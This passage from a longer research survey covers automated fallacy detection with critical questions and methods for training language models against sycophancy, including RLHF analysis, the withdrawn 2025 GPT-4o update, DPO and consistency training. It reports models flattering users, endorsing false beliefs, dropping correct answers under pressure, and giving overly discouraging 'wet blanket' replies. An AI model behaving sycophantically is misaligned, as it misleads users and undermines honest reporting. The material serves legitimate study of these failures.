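The most literal way to automate the theory is to have a program identify an argument's scheme and then answer that scheme's critical questions. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2025), in *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering*, built a system with these two stages. The first stage classifies a written argument into one of 20 schemes, which determines the questions. The second stage answers each question yes or no. An unfavourable answer marks the argument as potential misinformation, and the corresponding question serves as the explanation.

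The training data began as 4,000 arguments written by an OpenAI model, one for and one against each of 100 topics in every scheme. Experts kept the 3,566 that fitted the intended scheme and answered 4,687 critical questions about 1,794 of them. They agreed only moderately on the answers (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some questions have no clear right answer for a model to learn.

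The first stage scored 99.2 out of 100 on F1 for textbook-style arguments, but 1.0 for arguments from real broadcast debates. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Merging the 20 schemes into 8 groups and training on some of the real arguments raised the debate score to 44.8. Real arguments are hard to classify because people leave out much of what they mean. One speaker said that there was still work to do because "we" had to embed the successes so far. The experts classed this as an argument from waste, the pattern in which stopping now would throw away earlier efforts, but nothing in the wording signals it. Pinto had made a similar point about human analysts, who can often recognise a scheme only after working out the unstated premises.

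Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence tested the second stage only on the textbook-style arguments. A small model trained for the task scored 73.9 when it also received the experts' supporting evidence. GPT-4, without special training, scored about 63 with or without that evidence, and it answered yes to 53.3% of the questions whose correct answer was no. Both models are old, and a current one would probably do better.

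One of the paper's examples shows a problem with the rule for flagging arguments that a newer model wouldn't remove. Someone argues that gun owners should have to pass checks and training, as drivers do. The critical question is whether any differences between the two cases undermine the comparison. The system answers yes and flags the argument. Any two cases differ somehow, so the answer depends on judging which differences matter. The trained model got this question wrong more often than right.

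### Systems that ask the questions

A less ambitious system can ask good questions and leave the answers to people. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to build such a system, in which 13 teams submitted results. Each system received a short contribution to a debate and had to produce three critical questions about it. The organisers had 220 such texts, from sources including US presidential debates and a BBC radio programme on moral issues, and kept 34 for the final test. Journalists who specialise in misinformation had labelled about 22 reference questions per text as useful, unhelpful or invalid. A program gave each new question the label of the most similar reference question, and the organisers judged by hand any question without a close match.

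*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. One model, the Questioner, wrote eight questions about each text, four with the relevant schemes and their standard questions in the prompt and four without. A second model, the Judge, picked the best three and was told to treat overlap between questions as a sign of importance. The winning version used GPT-4o in both roles, and 69 of its 102 questions (67.6%) were useful, compared with 64 for the runner-up and 54 for the better of the organisers' two baseline models, which were run with one simple prompt.

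Walton's schemes gave limited help. In Favero and colleagues' trials with smaller models, 57.7% of questions were useful without schemes, 56.5% with them, and 62.4% with a mixture of both. Three of the top four teams used schemes, but two other teams tried them and dropped them, one because the questions became rigid. The mixture probably works because the standard questions cover the usual weak points and the free ones cover those specific to the text.

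Choosing among the questions was harder than writing them. When Favero and colleagues picked three of the eight at random, 55.9% were useful, and using the Judge raised this only to 59.3%. A perfect choice would have reached 93.5%. So the small Questioner was already writing enough good questions, but the Judge was little better than chance at selecting them.

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) lists the usual faults of questions written by models: they are too generic, bring in ideas that aren't in the text, reason badly, or merely test reading comprehension. Calvo Figueras and colleagues also found systems questioning the wrong speaker's argument. When a debate moderator accused Donald Trump of having lied for years, many systems wrote further questions for Trump instead of testing the moderator's accusation.

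The scores also don't measure whether a model can tell a good argument from a bad one. A question is useful if its answer could challenge the argument, and a model can ask useful questions about a good argument too.

### Prompts and patterns for naming fallacies

Other researchers have kept the older aim of putting a name to each fallacy, and use questions or patterns to help the model choose the name. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, start with a short text such as "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks." Their method has four steps:

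1. A model writes a counterargument to the text, an explanation of its reasoning, and a statement of its goal.
2. The model turns each of these into a question about the text.
3. The model classifies the text with the help of each question separately, and the program records how confident it was.
4. The model sees all three questions, ranked by confidence, and gives a final label.

They tried this on five collections covering 29 types of fallacy. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 40% to 49% on LOGIC, a collection of examples from educational websites, and from 18% to 78% on climate news. Questions based on explanations helped most, followed by those based on goals. Counterarguments helped least, and in some failed cases they led the model to side issues. This suggests that, for a model in a conversation, asking how an argument is meant to work is a better first check than arguing the other side.

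Some of the generated questions were loaded. For a remark about droughts and heatwaves, one was "What is the logical fallacy in this text and why is it problematic?" Any direct answer concedes that there is a fallacy. The remark did contain one, but the question led GPT-4 to misname it. If the argument were sound, the same question could lead the model to invent a fault.

Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, had models learn the patterns from examples instead of taking them from a book. The examples were the 1,807 in the LOGIC training set, each labelled with one of 13 types of fallacy. One model explained why each example was fallacious. A second model read all the examples and explanations for each type and extracted a few patterns, replacing the specific content with placeholders but keeping telling phrases. One pattern for the red herring is a shift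 of focus from the original issue to an irrelevant topic. The researchers then added the patterns to the classifying model's prompt.

This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62.7% to 73.2%, compared with 65.4% for standard logical forms taken from a website. The best result, 74.2%, came from o4-mini when the prompt also included a similar example of each type with an explanation. The patterns carried over less well to US presidential debates, where o4-mini's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 65.5%, although a score that weights every type equally improved. Patterns extracted from the debates did better, at 74.1%.

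Every example in LOGIC is a fallacy, so these figures measure only how well a model identifies the type of fallacy. We need different tests to measure whether models can tell a fallacy from a proper use of the same scheme.

### Why a question is better than a label

The strongest reason to prefer critical questions to fallacy labels is that the conversation can continue and the argument can improve. Asking whether the engineer has ever measured sick days shows the user what is missing, so they can go and find it, whereas calling the remark about the engineer an "appeal to authority" shows only that something is wrong.

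An unnecessary question also does less harm than a wrong label, because it takes only one reply to answer, while applying the label accuses someone of bad reasoning. Labels are often ambiguous. When Papadopulos and colleagues let o4-mini name the five closest patterns for each text, its first choice was right 66.7% of the time, but the right type was among the five 88.5% of the time. Some of the wrong first choices were reasonable readings. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) adds that using a model to classify or to answer encourages people to think of truth as absolute, whereas questions leave room for their own judgement. That argument seems less persuasive, since some questions do have right answers and a model shouldn't hide them.

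Critical questions also have a weakness, because users can make up the answers. The UNESCO tests on climate science pressured the models partly with invented evidence. A user who invents a study will also invent its sample size when asked, so the model still has to check the answer or say that it can't.

### Teaching people to question arguments

Musi, Carmi and colleagues built two earlier chatbots to help the public and journalists spot fallacious arguments in the news. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LFTutor, a language model tutor that holds a longer discussion with a student who thinks a fallacious passage from a US presidential debate is sound. LFTutor uses Stephen Toulmin's division of an argument into a claim, the grounds for it, and the warrant (the assumption connecting the two), rather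 than Walton's schemes.

LFTutor first checks each student reply against a stored list of the points on which tutor and student disagree, and asks for something new if the student is repeating old examples or assumptions. It then works out what the reply lacks and picks one response: explaining the flaw, asking for evidence, challenging an assumption, or refuting a complete but faulty argument. Finally, a second model checks that the response does what it was chosen to do.

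Shi and colleagues ran 1,000 conversations between each tutor and a student played by GPT-4o, and had another model check them for eight faults, such as drifting off topic. On average, LFTutor avoided a given fault in 84.5% of conversations, compared with 31.2% for GPT-4o with a simple tutoring prompt and 61.5% for GPT-4o with a prompt that also listed the faults to avoid. LFTutor held its position in 87.9% of conversations, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o with the simple prompt. The student always defended a fallacy, so the experiment didn't test whether a tutor would recognise a good objection and revise its position.

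Twenty people then debated with both LFTutor and the simple version, and rated LFTutor more helpful, at 4.15 out of 5 against 3.35. These results measure the quality of the dialogue and how helpful people found it. Shi and colleagues report no test of whether participants became better at spotting fallacies, which would have required giving them new arguments before and after the sessions.

### What critical questions miss at turn 4

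At turn 4 of the air-filter conversation, the user demands proof that the filters did nothing. A demand is not an argument, so it follows no scheme and has no critical questions. A generous critic could rebuild it as an argument from ignorance, in which the filters may have worked because nobody has proved that they did nothing. The obvious questions would then be who has to prove what, and to what standard. These are the right questions, but the user and the model settled the standard at turn 2, and the wording of turn 4 doesn't show it.

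The same demand would be fair if the model had said at turn 3 that the filters did nothing. A system that reads only the latest message can't tell the two cases apart, however good its questions are. A larger collection of short examples wouldn't help much either. LOGIC groups its cases of moved goalposts with several other fallacies in one class, and none of the five patterns that Papadopulos and colleagues list for that class mentions a changing standard.

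LFTutor's list of disagreements comes closer, because it carries information from one turn to the next. In a small trial, the tutor held its position in 88% of conversations with that step and 78% without it. But the list records only what the student disputes, not what the student and tutor have agreed would settle the matter.

Walton meant schemes to be applied with the type of dialogue in mind. As Godden and Walton quote him, a listener who accepts the premises should accept the conclusion if the scheme is appropriate to the type of dialogue. A system could therefore also ask whether each move, even one that contains no argument, shifts the goalposts. To answer that, the model would need a commitment store, which records the claims each speaker is committed to.

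## Training models not to give way under pressure

Many AI developers train a model to keep a correct answer until someone gives it a reason to change, without asking it to name fallacies or work out what kind of dialogue it is in. They rely on the idea that a model, like someone who has added up a restaurant bill twice, can stand by its answer without being able to explain what is wrong with an argument against it.

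There is a strong case for training a model to keep its answer until new evidence arrives. No list of fallacies is ever complete, but a model that holds on to "no effect shown" in this way can withstand a trick that nobody has catalogued. It also doesn't have to match messy real arguments to textbook patterns, the step where systems based on argumentation schemes did worst. Claude Code's behaviour in the immigration experiment showed that a model can recognise a bad move and still fail to resist it. In the air-filter conversation, a model that kept repeating its answer from turn 3 would say nothing false until the user corrected the figures at turn 8.

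The difficulty is teaching the model what counts as a reason, because training on people's preferences can teach it that disapproval is one.

### How human feedback can reward agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores responses with a reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons of responses, and penalises the language model for straying too far from its original version. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when this process makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief.

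In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(s × r), where r is the reward for that response and s is the strength of the training. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add to 1.

Training on human preferences can quickly make a model more likely to endorse a false claim. Suppose a user falsely claims that the filters cut sick days. Before training, the model endorses the claim in 20% of its responses and corrects it in the rest. The people comparing responses prefer the endorsement two times out of three. A standard reward model represents these 2-to-1 odds as a reward difference of log 2, or about 0.69, so each unit of training strength doubles the odds that the model endorses the claim.

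| Training strength | Odds of endorsing against correcting | Share of responses that endorse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

A mild preference among raters has turned a model that usually corrected the user into one that usually agrees. A model that started out nearly certain changes much less. For example, a strength of 3 would raise the rate at which it endorses the claim from 1% to about 7%.

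Responses don't all earn the same reward, so the general result concerns averages. Endorsements become more common exactly when the average of e^(s × r) is higher among endorsing responses than among correcting ones. Comparing average rewards is enough when training is weak, but when it is strong, a few endorsements with very high rewards can outweigh all the other responses. The reward is not always biased towards endorsement when raters prefer the endorsement in most pairs, because the reward model averages log-odds. A few pairs in which almost everyone prefers the correction can cancel out many slight preferences for the endorsement.

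Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, they generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, so human feedback pushed the model away from agreement on most of these prompts.

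They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. In their example, the smallest penalty that stops the amplification is log 2, which exactly cancels the raters' bias. They prove that their correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. Using it would also require a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which of the user's beliefs are false. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) had already used a similar penalty, based on signs of sycophancy inside the reward model, to make several open models less sycophantic.

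Another option is to keep the biased reward but tell the model about the bias. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) had a model check users' sums during training, and each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. More suggestible evaluators gave more reward for accepting a wrong sum. After training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums when the prompt described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, compared with 47.9% for a model trained the same way without the descriptions. The method is unreliable, though, since the model failed to learn the difference between evaluators in three of the nine training runs.

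### Capitulation begins before preference training

The theorems explain how training can amplify an existing tendency. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* examines when this tendency appears, and finds that two behaviours emerge at different stages. Base models already give weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight if it comes from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. The tendency to drop an answer because the user objects mostly develops later in training.

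In the test for this second behaviour, the model answered a multiple-choice question and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The researchers grouped the questions by how firmly the model held its answer. The three base models that gave usable results dropped at most 20% of their correct answers in nearly every group. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

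Capitulation appeared after fine-tuning on examples, before any preference training. In the Tülu 3 family it was highest at that point and preference training then reduced it, whereas in the OLMo 2 family it rose at every stage. Both patterns are compatible with the theorems, because preference training can strengthen or weaken a habit the model learned earlier, depending on what the raters preferred. The study's results can't show which fine-tuning examples teach the habit. The main results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

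The trained models changed their answers even more often when users named an alternative. After a user said "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, the models switched to that option on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came before the question, they chose the wrong option on only 12–52%.

The study also gives a reason to distrust the number of changed answers as a measure of success. A model changes its answer only if the suggestion's influence exceeds the lead the model gave its original answer. Post-training multiplied that lead by 2 to 20, so a suggestion could influence a model as much as before and still change fewer answers. Rewarding a model for keeping its answers could therefore work by making it more confident in all of them, including the wrong ones.

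### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

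The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful separately, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company didn't say how much each change contributed.

The explanation fits a conjecture by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia. They expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because that person may hold the mistaken belief the response should have corrected. Thumbs-up ratings from users are this kind of feedback.

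OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because users tend to like sycophantic answers. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

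Developers now also report on sycophancy in system cards, the testing documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

### Examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

An early remedy was to show the model many cases in which the user's opinion has nothing to do with the right answer. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, generated such cases automatically:

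1. They turned labelled texts from 17 public collections into true and false claims. A review that someone had labelled as positive gives the true claim that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment, and adding "not" makes it false.
2. They added an invented person, such as a 69-year-old professor of linguistics, who agrees or disagrees with the claim regardless of whether it is true.
3. They showed the model each claim without the person's opinion, and discarded the claims that it got wrong.
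4. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples, mixed with ordinary training data.

The third step matters because a model that can't determine whether a claim is true can't learn why the right answer sometimes agrees with the user and sometimes doesn't, so it may learn to guess. One model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically without this step and was almost perfect with it.

In a test by Wei and colleagues, a user claiming to be a mathematics professor told the models that false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 were right. Before the extra training, the models tended to agree with the user, although all but the smallest almost always rejected such sums when the user gave no opinion. Afterwards, the three larger models rejected nearly all the false sums, even when the user endorsed them. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began to accept every false sum. On political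 and philosophical questions, which the training data didn't cover, the models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10% less often.

The examples also misrepresent expert opinion. The prompts describe a professor of linguistics commenting on a claim "about the field of Linguistics", and on Walton's account her opinion should carry some weight. In the training data it has no bearing on whether the claim is true, because a program chose it without regard to the truth. A model that fully learned to disregard such opinions would ignore real linguists too.

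### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a set of prompts, each with a preferred response w and a rejected response l. For each response, they measure how much more likely the model has become to produce it since training began:

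gain(w) = log( probability of w now / probability of w before training )

The training then reduces this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( β × ( gain(w) − gain(l) ) )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. At the start both gains are 0, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. The difference in gains is then 2 log 2, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most effect on pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round.

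DPO has the same objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback, so if raters favour agreement, it will also train the model to agree. But for sycophancy, developers can make the preference pairs without raters. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) gave a model each question twice, once plainly and once with a user saying they preferred a wrong answer. They used the response to the plain question as the preferred response and the response to the version with the user's preference as the rejected one.

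### Consistency training

Consistency training uses the same two versions of each question but no rejected response. The model answers the plain question. The developer then adds an irrelevant cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer, and fine-tunes the model to give its original answer anyway. No human has to write or label a response.

This method has several versions. Irpan and colleagues also applied it to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Their loss is the average squared difference between the activations with and without the cue, computed over the text that both prompts share. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) introduces a version that uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving the suggested answer about as often with the cue as without it.

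The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model in Irpan and colleagues' experiment avoided siding with a user's wrong suggestion.

| Model | No extra training | DPO | Consistent answers | Consistent activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
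| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 73.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Training for consistent answers helped every model, though Gemini 2.5 Flash had little room to improve. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini worse, possibly because Gemini already resisted most wrong suggestions. Many of its rejected responses would then have been correct, and DPO would have pushed it away from them.

Training a model on its own answers also helps preserve its accuracy. When Irpan and colleagues used answers from GPT-3.5, a much older model, Gemini's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they used Gemini's own answers, accuracy fell only to 89.1%.

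Because consistency training uses the model's own answers, it also can't correct an answer that was wrong to begin with. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns that the method can reinforce a model's existing bad behaviour. Irpan and colleagues recommend filtering out prompts on which the model behaves badly even without a cue.

The benefit may not carry over to conversations. In training, the cue often comes before the question, but someone arguing with a model objects after it has answered. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four versions of the method, always placing the cue first. When they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, two of the versions prevented less than a tenth of the errors the cue caused. Correct suggestions also lost about as much influence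 as wrong ones, which is a serious drawback if users are often right.

### Splitting the reward into five terms

A model can resist pressure by ignoring everything the user says. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a reward meant to prevent this, based on two definitions. In the paper's notation, Q is a question, C is evidence for the user's opinion, C′ is evidence against it, and P is pressure, such as a claim to be an expert.

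- A model has pressure independence if its responses to P, C and Q follow the same probabilities as its responses to C and Q alone, at every level of pressure.
- A model has evidence responsiveness if its responses to P, C and Q differ from its responses to P, C′ and Q.

In the air-filter case, C might be that sick days in the office without filters stayed at 200, and C′ that they fell to 188. The pressure might be a user who says, "As a doctor, I know these filters work." The first definition requires the model's answer to stay the same despite this remark, and the second requires it to change when 200 becomes 188. A model that always replied "no effect shown" would meet the first definition but not the second.

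The training data consisted of 800 groups, drawn equally from mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion. In each group, the model answered the question with C and with C′ without pressure, and the researchers kept the group only if the two answers contradicted each other. They then added three levels of pressure to each version, always in favour of the same opinion.

The reward compares each new response with the baseline, the model's own answer to the same evidence without pressure. A separate language model estimates the probability that one text implies or contradicts another.

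| Term | How the program calculates it |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 minus the probability that the baseline contradicts the response |
| Context fidelity | Probability that the baseline implies the response |
| Position consistency | Probability that the baseline implies the response, minus the probability that it contradicts it; used only when the evidence opposes the user |
| Agreement penalty | 1 if the response hedges, plus the probability that the user's opinion implies the response |
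| Factual correctness | Same calculation as context fidelity; used only for mathematics and physics |

The total is a weighted sum, with the agreement penalty subtracted. It includes position consistency because a vague response could avoid contradicting the baseline without adopting the position that the evidence supports.

Mohsin and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the answers it gave when not under pressure, then used reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model wrote four responses to each prompt, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. On factual questions under the strongest pressure, Llama 3.1 kept its position 95.3% of the time before training, 80.9% after fine-tuning and 97.1% after reinforcement learning. The drop after fine-tuning is more evidence that fine-tuning on examples can make a model give way more easily, even when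 none of the examples shows a model giving way.

Across seven models, the average share of positions kept under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on questions of opinion. These gains are small because the models already did well. Five models had more room to improve in a separate test, in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Sycophancy rates fell by about 16 percentage points in every model but remained between 53% and 64%.

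The researchers also removed the terms one at a time. Without the pressure resistance term, the difference between responses to weak and strong pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15. Without the position consistency term, the difference between responses to opposite evidence fell from 0.42 to 0.24. So these two terms seem to train different abilities.

Other parts of the reward are less convincing. The factual correctness term uses the same formula as context fidelity, so it gives context fidelity extra weight but doesn't check whether the response is true. The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user, so the reward discourages some justified agreement. Under this method, the model should also follow every piece of evidence in the prompt, which could leave it open to invented studies.

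### What each approach would do in the air-filter conversation

The simplest version of direct training rewards the model for giving the same answer before and after the user's message. The table compares this with the two approaches from the theory of argument, assuming the model should keep its answer from turn 3, "no effect shown".

| Turn | Reward for an unchanged answer | Record of the dialogue | Critical questions |
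|---|---|---|---|
| 4: proof that the filters did nothing | Penalises dropping the answer, but not accepting the new standard | Shows that the demand departs from the agreed test | Don't apply, because a demand isn't an argument |
| 5: why the filters worked better in winter | Doesn't penalise explaining the supposed difference | Shows that nobody has accepted that the filters worked | Don't apply unless someone first extracts the assumption |
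| 6: favourable findings only, in a "neutral" report | Doesn't penalise leaving out the comparison | Identifies an illicit shift if readers count as a party | Could reveal what the finished report leaves out |
| 7: a separate sales text | May penalise a legitimate text for taking a different position | Allows it | Could find gaps that readers expect in a sales text |
| 8: a corrected figure | Penalises a justified revision | Allows it and requires a new conclusion | Can ask where the new figure came from |

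At turn 4, a model might reply that it can't prove the filters did nothing. This is true, and the model hasn't withdrawn its answer, but it has let the user disregard the comparison they had agreed to use. Detecting this requires a record of that agreement.

The loaded question at turn 5 is the hardest case for direct training. A model that gives shut windows as the cause has accepted the question's assumption without changing its answer to the original question. The developer could repeat the original question outside the conversation after each turn. This would catch a model that now answers that the filters worked, but not one that answers "no effect shown" when asked directly and still explains the winter difference in the conversation.

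Consistency training has a similar problem, because removing the user's opinion from the prompt leaves the assumption in the question. Someone would have to notice the assumption before the developer could pair the question with a neutral one, such as whether the filters worked better in winter. Mohsin and colleagues' results suggest that training against pressure won't solve this by itself. On another set of tests, their method reduced two kinds of sycophancy by 11 to 18 points but did not improve performance where the model needed to challenge a premise.

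Comparing the model's answers will reveal the change at turn 6 if the model states that the filters worked, but not if it slants the report only by leaving out the other office, because then there is no new answer to compare. A reward could require the model to mention the comparison with the other office in every text it writes, but that would spoil the sales text at turn 7. To treat the two requests differently, the reward has to depend on what each text is for.

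Splitting the reward helps most at turn 8. The corrected figure is part of the evidence, so the baseline changes with it and the model earns more reward by revising its answer than by repeating it. But the model would earn just as much by accepting an invented figure. A sensible safeguard is to ask critical questions about where the correction came from.

### The data each approach needs

DPO needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, which can come from raters or from the model itself. Wei and colleagues' method needs claims that the model can already judge. Consistency training needs only questions and cues, while the split reward also needs opposing evidence for each question. A program can generate most of this data in large quantities, which is a big practical advantage for direct training.

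Data for the other approaches cost more. Systems based on argumentation schemes have relied on experts to label arguments and answer critical questions about them. To train a model on dialogue types, researchers would need whole conversations labelled with their purpose, the agreed standard of proof, each party's commitments and any change the parties accepted.

Direct training can use easily produced data because the developer has decided in advance that the cue is irrelevant. With a real user's objection, someone has to judge whether it is a reason to change the answer, and that can't be decided in advance. Theories of argument address how to make this judgement.

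The theories could therefore help people write better training examples. One useful pair would place the demand from turn 4 after two different histories. In the first, the model has claimed only "no effect shown" and should repeat that. In the second, it has said that the filters did nothing, so it should defend or withdraw that claim. A model that learned a fixed response to the wording of the demand would get one of the two wrong, the second if it held firm and the first if it gave way.

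## Judging arguments by general rules or by the strength of their evidence

Whoever writes training examples like these has to decide which reply is right. Walton would decide based on the kind of dialogue. His critics doubt that the kind of dialogue can determine whether a move is fair or an argument is good. Some would apply the same rules to every discussion, others would ask how much an argument should change a person's belief, and others would stop labelling fallacies altogether.

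### Objections to dialogue types

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2007), in *The Contextuality of Fallacies*, agree with Walton that a move can be reasonable in one context and fallacious in another, but they think his dialogue types mix norms with descriptions. Walton and Krabbe write that the types aren't meant to describe real behaviour. Yet Walton supports the idea of a shift with a field study in which students could tell, from a change in the way people spoke, that a classroom discussion had become a personal chat. This is evidence of how conversations go, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to follow different rules after the change.

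The mixture causes the most trouble with quarrels. Walton and Krabbe write that an outrageous fallacy may be the best way to persuade an audience in a quarrel. This may be true as a description of quarrels, but insults don't become good arguments because a user has started a quarrel with a model.

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser also ask what the notion of a shift adds. When Walton's finance minister tries to bargain with his critics, they argue, we can just say that an offer is out of place in a discussion of whether a tax exemption is justified. They are right that calling the move a shift to negotiation doesn't make it any more faulty, but knowing where a move would fit helps a model decide what to do next. A model that recognises at turn 6 that one-sided findings belong in a sales text can offer to write one, instead of only refusing.

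Another objection is that the original dialogue may be impossible to identify. Walton looks back from the suspicious move and judges it by the goals of that dialogue, but van Eemeren and Houtlosser see a hint of circularity in this and no clear way to get an answer. They add that Walton himself seems to accept a shift that only one party made, so agreement can't always be necessary. Identifying the original dialogue is harder for a scholar reading a transcript than for a model in the conversation, which can ask the user what they agreed to do. Asking won't help if the conversation never had a settled purpose. In that case the user hasn't shifted away from anything, and the model and user can only agree on a purpose now.

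Their last objection is that someone accused of an illicit shift can always say the move was a proposal to start a new dialogue, in which it would be acceptable. The user at turn 6 could say, "I was only suggesting that we write something more persuasive." A model can take this excuse literally. A proposal needs the other party's consent, and the model can refuse consent while the report is still labelled "neutral".

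### The rules of critical discussion

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's theory, pragma-dialectics, starts from an ideal they call a critical discussion, in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion by testing the disputed position. In four stages, the parties find out what they disagree about, agree on starting points and rules, exchange arguments and doubts, and decide whether the position has been defended successfully. Ten rules apply, and breaking any of them is a fallacy.

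| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Freedom | Let the other party state positions and question yours |
| Burden of proof | Defend your position when asked |
| Standpoint | Attack only a position the other party has really taken |
| Relevance | Defend your position with arguments that bear on it |
| Unstated premises | Admit to what you left unsaid, and don't invent unstated premises for others |
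| Starting points | Don't treat a premise as agreed when it isn't, or reject one that is |
| Argument schemes | Choose a suitable pattern of argument and apply it correctly |
| Validity | Make sure the conclusion follows once the unstated premises are added |
| Closure | Give up a position you failed to defend, and give up doubts that the other party has conclusively answered |
| Usage | Speak clearly and interpret others with care |

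The freedom rule distinguishes Walton's two threats without reference to dialogue types. The professor threatens the student to stop him from arguing, whereas the union leader who warns of a strike leaves the employer free to argue.

In van Eemeren and Houtlosser's version of the theory, the norms are the same everywhere, but the criteria for checking whether someone has met them vary with the "activity type", an established practice such as a trial or a political debate. For example, a lawyer who appeals to a legal code has to meet different criteria from a politician who appeals to an authority in a debate. The theory also allows people to argue to win, choosing the topics, wording and evidence that suit them, as long as they don't break a rule in doing so.

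At turn 4, the user breaks the standpoint rule by demanding a defence of "the filters did nothing", which the model never claimed. The user also breaks the rule on starting points by rejecting the comparison that both parties had accepted as the test. That rule also forbids treating a claim as agreed when it isn't, and the question at turn 5 does this by assuming that the filters worked. A model can identify these violations without classifying the dialogue, but it needs a record of what each party has claimed and accepted.

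Turn 6 is harder for the theory. Choosing favourable evidence is normal in a critical discussion, and the user isn't preventing the model from objecting. The rules apply only if we treat the report as one side of a discussion with its readers. The user then hides that the report defends a position by calling it "neutral", and so avoids defending that position. But the model can't show that leaving out the other office is a fault unless it knows what readers can expect of a neutral report, which means identifying the activity. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser's objection about identifying the context therefore applies to their own theory too.

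A single ideal can also be the wrong one for some arguments. *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci, 2015) gives the example of a televised debate between presidential candidates, who are trying to win over voters, not resolve their differences. If the debate is judged as a critical discussion, most of their moves are fallacies, even though they are reasonable ways to win over voters. If the theory instead excludes such debates, it leaves out what most people consider a typical case of arguing. Walton's approach seems better here, because a model helping a candidate rehearse shouldn't advise her to concede on stage as soon as her opponent makes a good point.

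### Conversations with several goals at once

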